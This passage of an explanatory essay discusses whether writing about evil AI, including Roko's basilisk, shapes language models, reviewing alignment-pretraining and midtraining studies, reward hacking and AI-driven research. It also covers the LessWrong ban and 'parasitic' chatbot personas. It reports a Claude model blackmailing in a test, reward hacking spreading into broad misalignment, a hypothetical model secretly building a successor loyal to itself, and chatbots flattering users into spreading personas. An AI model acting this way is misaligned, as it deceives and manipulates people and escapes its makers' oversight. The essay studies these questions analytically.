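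A direct test would be expensive, because Anthropic would have to pretrain a model like Opus 4 again without the text about evil AI, change nothing else, and repeat the blackmail test. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* is the closest published comparison, but it was far too small to manage a company's email, as the blackmail test requires.

### Blaming the writers

Anthropic had written that it "believed" this was the source, but others soon dropped the qualification. The Indian Express reported that the company had traced the behaviour to online posts about evil AI. Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's post, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then added, "Maybe me too." Thubron, in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, summed up the company's explanation as "so it's our fault". Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of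 blaming humanity for its own product's behaviour.

The LessWrong post makes the same complaint at greater length. Its author thinks that some present misbehaviour probably comes from models imitating characters in their training data. But novelists and safety researchers mostly had no idea that anyone would train an AI on their work, and the companies chose what to train on. If a company knew its training data would produce a dangerous machine and built it anyway, the company would be responsible. The author also worries that the theory pressures critics of AI companies to keep quiet, which would benefit the companies.

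Anthropic's technical post is about what the company can do with its own training data, and the company did not ask anybody to keep quiet. The theory could be partly true even if it is convenient for AI companies.

*Alignment Pretraining* used about 5.5 billion tokens of extra documents about badly behaved AIs, which is about 40,000 novels at three words for every four tokens and 100,000 words to a novel. The documents raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 51 per cent before post-training, but after post-training the model was better behaved than if it had never trained on them. A single essay, or the messages that some chatbot users post in the hope of influencing future models, would make up a minute part of such a collection. Rare and distinctive ideas, such as the paperclips, may have more influence than their share of the text suggests, but only the developer can choose when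 in training to use them.

### How deep does the new text go?

A developer could use extra documents to shape how a model interprets its later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour) could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand. Such documents are useful because examples of good behaviour often fit more than one motive. A shop assistant who always gives the correct change might be honest, or might do it only because the manager is watching.

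Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the strength of this effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a model chooses crews to send out on trading ships. In midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained the model on extra documents describing AIs that follow a charter of fair rules even when another crew would be cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required, so that either following the charter or saving money would explain every choice. In tests where the two motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

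The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that put profit above the charter. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, even though it had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents and related text. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheaper crew.

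The documents also failed to make models reliably follow rules that the examples left out. When the researchers fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without training on the charter documents. That is a real improvement, but the model still broke those two rules almost half the time, which is too often for it to be trusted.

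*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model says and what it does. The paper studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to get a high score without doing the work. Models that learn to cheat sometimes become misaligned much more broadly, perhaps because they have learned from human writing that people who cheat are bad in other ways too. To try to break this link, Jose and Stastny added training documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models spoke well of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling models during the reward-hacking training itself that cheating was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment.

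This result is hard to reconcile with earlier work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who eliminated the wider misalignment with documents that broke the same link, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Jose and Stastny explain their own result by saying that documents are good at creating new associations but unreliable at overriding old ones. If so, whether the method works may depend on the type and number of documents, and no one can yet predict how many are enough.

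In follow-up tests at OpenAI, documents about misaligned AIs reportedly improved behaviour in most settings about as much as documents about aligned ones. That would fit a surprising result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where a model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour turned out better after post-training. A model may benefit mainly from learning what misalignment is, whether the AIs it reads about are aligned or misaligned. If so, frightening texts about AI do not necessarily make the models trained on them behave worse.

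### Remove the bad stories or add good ones?

Adding examples of good AIs to the training data works better than filtering out text about evil AI, though the LessWrong critic weakly favours filtering out stories about psychotic machines. Tice and colleagues found that doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. They think filtering may have left the model uninformed about the issues rather than well behaved, because its training data had hardly any examples of an AI facing a serious choice. A thorough filter would also have removed many of their documents about good AIs, because they describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it.

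A filter can't remove the underlying ideas either. A model could learn from the Spanish conquest of the Americas that the strong often overpower the weak, and from the history of the horse what may happen to creatures that have lost their economic value. If its makers connected it to the internet, it could soon find everything they had filtered out. Filtering makes more sense for narrow technical material. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when someone is watching.

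Developers can cheaply add stories of well-behaved AI late in training, and Anthropic already uses such stories for Claude. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) argues that people should also write better stories, because AI models have been trained on so many frightening ones about AI. The LessWrong critic expects many cheerful stories to be naive, because a realistic future in which things go well is hard to imagine.

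The critic's deeper objection is that good stories give a model a character to play, and models learn in pretraining to play millions of characters. People regularly talk chatbots out of their usual character. A superintelligence would have to stay in character permanently, including in situations that nobody could test beforehand, such as discovering that it could overpower its makers. Even without science fiction, it could work out that staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, which AI safety researchers call *instrumental convergence*.

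Instrumental convergence is a strong objection to relying on stories alone, which Anthropic says it does not do. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that aligning a superintelligence is still unsolved. But instrumental convergence explains only why a machine with bad goals would be dangerous, and the text a machine was trained on might help determine its goals.

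### A machine's character and its existence

All of these experiments concern the character of a model that somebody had already decided to build. But a model's character can indirectly affect whether people build the next one. OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026 because its models had misbehaved, and a company whose models behave well has less reason to stop. Companies can also sell a reliable model for more kinds of work, and so raise more money to build the next one. If stories about AI affect the finished models at all, those about admirable AIs might therefore bring a superintelligence slightly closer, and those about evil ones might delay it. Both effects are probably small compared with those of sales and competition.

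### Models that help to build their successors

Writing has had a more direct link to building AI since AI companies began using their models for AI research. A model learns from text that people wrote, then does part of the work of building a more capable model. On this view, human writing now helps build the machine even if it persuades no one.

AI models already do some of the work of building AI, and their share is growing. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work. Both figures are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and it used its own models to judge which work Claude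 was leading.

Progress has not sped up nearly as much as those figures might suggest. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safety report on the model it launched in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This can happen because coding is only part of research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 40 writing code and 60 choosing experiments, waiting for chips to run them and interpreting the results. If a model does the coding in four days, the project takes 64 days, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days.

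The loop could become much stronger if models also did the work of the other 60 days. Each new model would then help produce the next one sooner. But improvements may become harder to find, and chips take time to make, so such a loop can either weaken or keep accelerating.

For speculation about superintelligence to help create one through training data, it must contribute something that code, mathematics and technical papers do not. A model learns to program from programs, and to design neural networks from papers and manuals about them. It could still learn to debug code if nobody had ever written about machines taking over the world.

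*Alignment Pretraining* reports that removing nearly all discussion of AI from the training data, while keeping basic technical knowledge of the subject, lowered the average test score by only about one percentage point. The filtered model did as well as the ordinary one on the mathematics test and on a broad test of knowledge. These results give no sign that speculative writing makes a model more capable. They are limited evidence, though, because the models were far too weak to do AI research and none of the seven tests measured it. The effect on research skills could be larger.

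Writing about AI might affect how a capable model behaves when it does AI research. The experiment included a question, based on *AI 2027*, about whether a model would secretly build a successor loyal to itself. The choice was imaginary for the small models tested, but a model that leads a quarter of a company's research could one day face something like it. If that model has learned from human writing that an AI in its position betrays its makers, it might do the same, and the next model could be loyal to it instead of to them.

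Models also write some of the text that trains other models. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the conversations in which an AI advises people about ethical dilemmas, then rewrote the AI's answers to fit Claude's constitution. The trained model's rate of misbehaviour was about 1 per cent with the rewriting and 19 per cent without it. Sonnet 4 could do this work because it had learned from people how a thoughtful person gives advice. Human writing about ethics therefore affected the trained model indirectly, through Sonnet 4, and writing about evil machines could affect models in the same way.

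Whether such an influence grows or fades depends on how much of it each model passes on to the next. If each generation passes on half of a habit, an eighth is left after three generations. If each model exaggerates the habit in the text it writes, the habit could get stronger with each generation, unless the developers notice and remove it.

Speculation about superintelligence may matter most once models come to see themselves as superintelligent. Present models learn to see themselves as AI assistants, and much ordinary writing now describes assistants that are merely useful. But almost everything written about superintelligent machines is speculation, and much of it ends in disaster. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, worries that misalignment learned from text could become far worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman.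 Researchers could test a weak version of this now by telling a model that it is a superintelligence and checking whether it behaves worse.

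## Who has acted on the idea, and what followed?

Roko's argument could help to create a superintelligence only if people acted on it, whereas text can affect a language model without persuading anybody. The best place to look for people who acted on the argument is LessWrong, whose members were the first to read it.

### One person's nightmares

Roko expected readers to doubt that anyone could take the threat seriously enough for it to motivate them. He answered that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, was so worried that they had "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted this at the top of his angry reply, which the Alignment Forum's entry reproduces.

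This is second-hand evidence that one person was frightened. That person already belonged to an institute that wanted to create a benevolent superintelligence, and nothing in the passage suggests that the nightmares made them work harder or give more money.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and the discussion below it, and banned the topic for about five years. He said he wanted to spare people nightmares and to stop anyone from giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail by thinking about them in enough detail.

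Someone who read only that comment could easily conclude that he thought the threat was real. He wrote part of it in capitals, called Roko an idiot, and said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things". He later wrote on Reddit that he had been shocked that somebody who thought they had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet. He compared this to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals spray-paint walls with an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. He said his own mistake was failing to make clear that yelling at Roko did not mean agreeing with him.

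By then the affair had become an embarrassment, so Yudkowsky had a motive to play down his original alarm. But his 2010 comment partly supports the later account, because in it he already told people to ignore this kind of blackmail and doubted that anyone could fall victim to it.

Roko soon had regrets as well. In a later post he wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas".

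### How the ban spread the idea

The ban made people curious about the post. RationalWiki's editors wrote about it within months, and their account was the main source for several years because LessWrong's members could not discuss the argument on their forum. By 2014 the argument had reached readers of the webcomic xkcd and of Slate.

In the 2016 poll of LessWrong's current and former readers, 1,590 people said where they had read the argument. Of these, 323 named Roko's post, which Yudkowsky had deleted, and 314 named RationalWiki. About four in five had therefore read it somewhere other than Roko's post.

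The ban also misled outsiders into thinking that the forum's members accepted the argument. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, writers who repeated this claim cited only the moderation as evidence.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* traces a second error. RationalWiki said that people used the basilisk to win converts or even donations, but gave no example. Other websites then repeated the claim. One of them, Outer Places, wrote that Roko wanted everyone to work to appease the machine, although he opposed building it.

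All this may have affected who went into AI safety research. The Alignment Forum's entry suggests that an idea as odd as the basilisk might put off conventional computer scientists but also attract people who enjoy unusual ideas. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### How many people were frightened?

Slate described LessWrong's members as "freaked out" by the basilisk. Gwern had seen only a few members take it very seriously, and found it funny that outsiders who knew no such people claimed to know exactly whom it affected.

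The 2016 poll supports Gwern. About 21 per cent of those who answered said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, even for a moment, and more than half of these added that they worried about everything. The poll also asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 714 | 47% |
| **A few seconds to an hour** | 711 | 47% |
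| **A day to a week** | 80 | 5% |
| **A month or more** | 13 | 1% |

Only 29 people said they were worrying about it at the time, not counting 60 who said they worried about everything. The poll came six years after Roko's post, and people it had badly upset might have left the community or skipped the questions. Even so, the answers suggest lasting distress among a small number of people rather than a panic. Respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were especially likely to have worried.

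Even if the argument frightens you, you have no reason to act on it. Nobody can predict a superintelligence well enough for the threat to work, reading about it has not put you in danger, and helping to build such a machine would not make you any safer. A fear that lasts for weeks is worth talking about with a doctor or a friend, like any other persistent worry.

### Did anybody go on to build anything?

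Nobody seems to have documented anyone taking up AI work because of the basilisk. Such a person may still exist, since they might be too embarrassed to admit it. But the founders of the leading AI companies have left long records of their motives, and those records are about ambition, rivalry, money and ordinary fears of losing control.

The nearest thing to evidence about behaviour is the poll respondents' own reports of their donations. People who thought Roko's argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to Yudkowsky's institute. People who had ever worried about the basilisk, including those who did not believe in it, were also about twice as likely to have donated. The poll's organiser suspected that anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk was probably already worried about AI and donated for that reason.

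The amounts were small too. The believers reported giving $6,601 in total, about 5 per cent of all the donations that respondents reported, and they made up about 5 per cent of those who answered the question. A single person lying about a large gift could have changed the figures. By 2016 the institute was mainly studying how to make a superintelligence safe, so even someone who donated out of fear would not have funded much work on building one.

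The basilisk's most famous admirers treated it as a joke. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and Elon Musk contacted her in 2018 about the same pun. A press release for one of her later songs promised that future AI overlords would look kindly on anyone who listened to it. The joke cannot explain Musk's part in founding OpenAI, because he had helped to found it in 2015, before he contacted her.

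In the later LessWrong post, the author argued that a person frightened by the threat would be rational to speed up AI development. For people who could not bring themselves to work on it directly, the author suggested resigning from safety research or undermining efforts to warn the public. The author predicted that some deeply disturbed people would probably act on the threat, but did not name anyone who had.

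One reader replied that a terrible outcome should guide people's decisions only if it is likely enough as well as bad enough. He thought the basilisk might be a useful puzzle for professional decision theorists. For everyone else, he wrote, dwelling on it meant fearing something entirely hypothetical when more concrete dangers were more urgent.

Even someone who feared what the post describes would be unwise to follow its advice. Giving up safety research would make every kind of dangerous superintelligence more likely, including those that would treat people badly for reasons unrelated to Roko's argument.

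### The Zizians

Some journalists have connected the basilisk with a series of deaths in the United States linked to the Zizians, a small group that formed around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. The group emerged on the edge of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, to which many LessWrong readers belong. In January 2026, The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* reported that the group had links to six deaths since 2022: those of a California landlord, the parents of one member, a US Border Patrol agent, and two members of the group.

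Al-Sibai's February 2025 article, *Alleged Leader of Roko's Basilisk Murder Cult Says She Did Nothing Wrong*, named the group after the basilisk argument. Al-Sibai writes that the basilisk is central to LaSota's writings, along with animal rights. The Independent's report describes the group's shared beliefs as radical views about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence, and does not mention the basilisk.

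The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted a blog post in which she described coming to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, in which a machine would punish people for doing too little to reduce the risks to humanity. Someone who gave in to the threat LaSota described would stop trying to save the world, but would not necessarily help to build a machine.

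The reporting does not show that the basilisk caused any of the deaths, or that anyone in the group tried to build a superintelligence. No victim outside the group had any known connection to AI. A belief that is prominent in a leader's blog may not be what unites her followers or leads any of them to violence. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area organisation that teaches reasoning skills, blamed a broader habit of thought. She told the New York Times that expecting AI to bring either utopia or universal death was already part of the way towards a doomsday cult.

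The criminal cases are also unfinished. LaSota told a judge in 2025 that she had done nothing wrong. Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* (November 2026), which is openly hostile to the group, reported that she had pleaded not guilty to a federal firearms charge and that prosecutors had not charged her over any of the killings. Prosecutors have charged other members, including one who has pleaded not guilty to murdering the Border Patrol agent.

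### Chatbot users who post for a persona

Some chatbot users have done more for a machine than anyone is known to have done for the basilisk. In the spring of 2025, many ChatGPT users began to report that the chatbot had "awakened". *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes what some of them did next.

In these cases, the chatbot took on a persona, a character with its own name and style, and wrote mystical texts about spirals, recursion and its own awareness. The user posted these texts on Reddit, often under a joint signature. Some users also posted *seeds*, short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made *spores*, collections of text that record a persona in enough detail to revive it in a new chat or in another company's model. Users also published manifestos, many with the stated purpose of getting these ideas into the training data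 of the next generation of models.

Posting in public makes some sense if that is the aim. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, point out that a language model does not learn during a conversation. The conversation affects only its own continuation, unless a developer later adds the text to a training set. Lopez recommends that developers leave the users' posts out of training sets.

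Lopez found the cases by spending most of a month looking through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, without help from AI. The search was careful, but it was not a survey, and it was more likely to find people who post every day about an awakened chatbot than people who lost interest after one strange evening. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much any of them raises the risk.

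Lopez's March 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, reports that in about 30 per cent of cases the user started a project such as spreading seeds, founding an online community or campaigning for AI rights. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals since August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of the cases. Both figures are Lopez's own rough estimates, and nobody seems to have checked them independently.

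Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, for example by feeding false beliefs. One reader objected that this leaves out what the users think they are doing, and that those who post a chatbot's messages because they believe a sentient being needs their help are acting out of misguided kindness. Lopez agreed that many acted out of kindness or curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also flattered them into feeling important, as early witnesses of a new era. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that the discussion has been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites predicts.

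It is also unclear how much effect the seeds have. Lopez tried a few on a newer version of ChatGPT and got a similar persona about half the time. But GPT-4o produced the same themes with little prompting and no seed. Another reader compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other proteins could already fold that way. A seed might similarly trigger behavior the model had already learned.

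Shanahan and Singler had seen related behaviour a year before the wave of awakenings. In March 2024 Shanahan got Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to play a computer with godlike powers, and this computer announced the arrival of Maitreya, the future Buddha. Shanahan and Singler trace the imagery to sacred texts, science fiction and little-known online communities, and suggest thinking of the model as playing a character.

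These cases show that people will work for a machine because of what they believe about it, whether or not the belief is true, but they show little about superintelligence. The users wanted to help a character they thought already existed, out of affection or pity, and no future machine had threatened them. If a later model picked up the persona, it would talk differently but be no closer to outperforming people in every field.

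The users' one clear success was getting an existing product restored. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of withdrawing it, after its users campaigned for it. An OpenAI employee said that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages he received. Some of the campaigners were devoted to a persona, while others simply preferred the model's style, so the campaign was partly an ordinary customer complaint.

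### A religious reading

Lopez describes the users' ideas about the spiral as quasi-religious. The anthropologist Beth Singler, Shanahan's co-author, had already made a similar argument about the basilisk in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. She treats the basilisk as an example of *implicit religion*, a commitment that works like a religious one for people who don't see it as religious. She is especially interested in the community's expectation that the Singularity, the arrival of superhuman AI, will be a being with aims of its own. She finds this striking because the community says it wants to perfect human reasoning and looks down on religion.

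Her reading helps explain why the basilisk is so easy to remember and retell. The basilisk has an all-powerful judge, punishment after death and a duty that falls on people who have heard the message. Someone who grew up with stories about hell might find it frightening before working out whether the argument is valid.

But the resemblance to religion can also mislead. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* suggests that RationalWiki's editors got Roko's purpose backwards partly because they mistook a strange idea for the most similar religious one. Most of LessWrong's members rejected Roko's argument, so the religious reading fits the few who feared the basilisk, and the much larger audience that enjoyed the story, better than it fits the forum as a whole. The resemblance also cannot settle whether the argument is sound.

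### Would silence have been better?

An information hazard, in the strict sense, is a risk from spreading true information, such as a recipe for a deadly virus. The basilisk is a hazard only in a looser sense, because the argument almost certainly fails and the harm comes from people's distress. Yudkowsky saw no benefit in reading Roko's post, so he thought even a small chance of harm was enough reason not to show it to people.

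This is a reasonable case for never publishing the post, but a much weaker one for deleting it publicly after people have read it. Bostrom wrote in a paper on information hazards, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry, that "in many cases, the best response is no response", meaning that people should carry on as if the hazard did not exist. Yudkowsky instead responded in capital letters, which alerted people that there was something to look for.

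*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky's response was wrong whether or not the danger was real. If someone might have been able to repair the argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in a public thread. If nobody could, banning discussion of it for years was a poor way to teach people to be careful with ideas that really are dangerous.

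One commenter there thought such failures give censorship an undeservedly bad name, because nobody hears about the censorship that works. He said that moderators of Reddit's technology forum had used a program to remove every post about the carmaker Tesla, and that more than a year passed before anyone noticed. By the time Yudkowsky removed Roko's post, people had already read and discussed it, and they could repeat it on websites he did not control. If he had quietly removed it within minutes, the basilisk might now be unknown.

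Another commenter pointed out that dull writing can protect dangerous knowledge better than a ban. Experts publish such knowledge, but on page 425 of the third volume of a textbook, where hardly anyone who wants to do harm will find it. Roko's post was dense and full of technical terms, so it might have had much the same protection if Yudkowsky had ignored it.

The Alignment Forum's entry warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident. A hazard such as a virus recipe calls for different treatment because it stays dangerous however well people understand it, whereas understanding the basilisk argument removes most of its danger. While the ban lasted, a frightened person could read the threat on RationalWiki, but the people who knew the objections best could not explain them on LessWrong.
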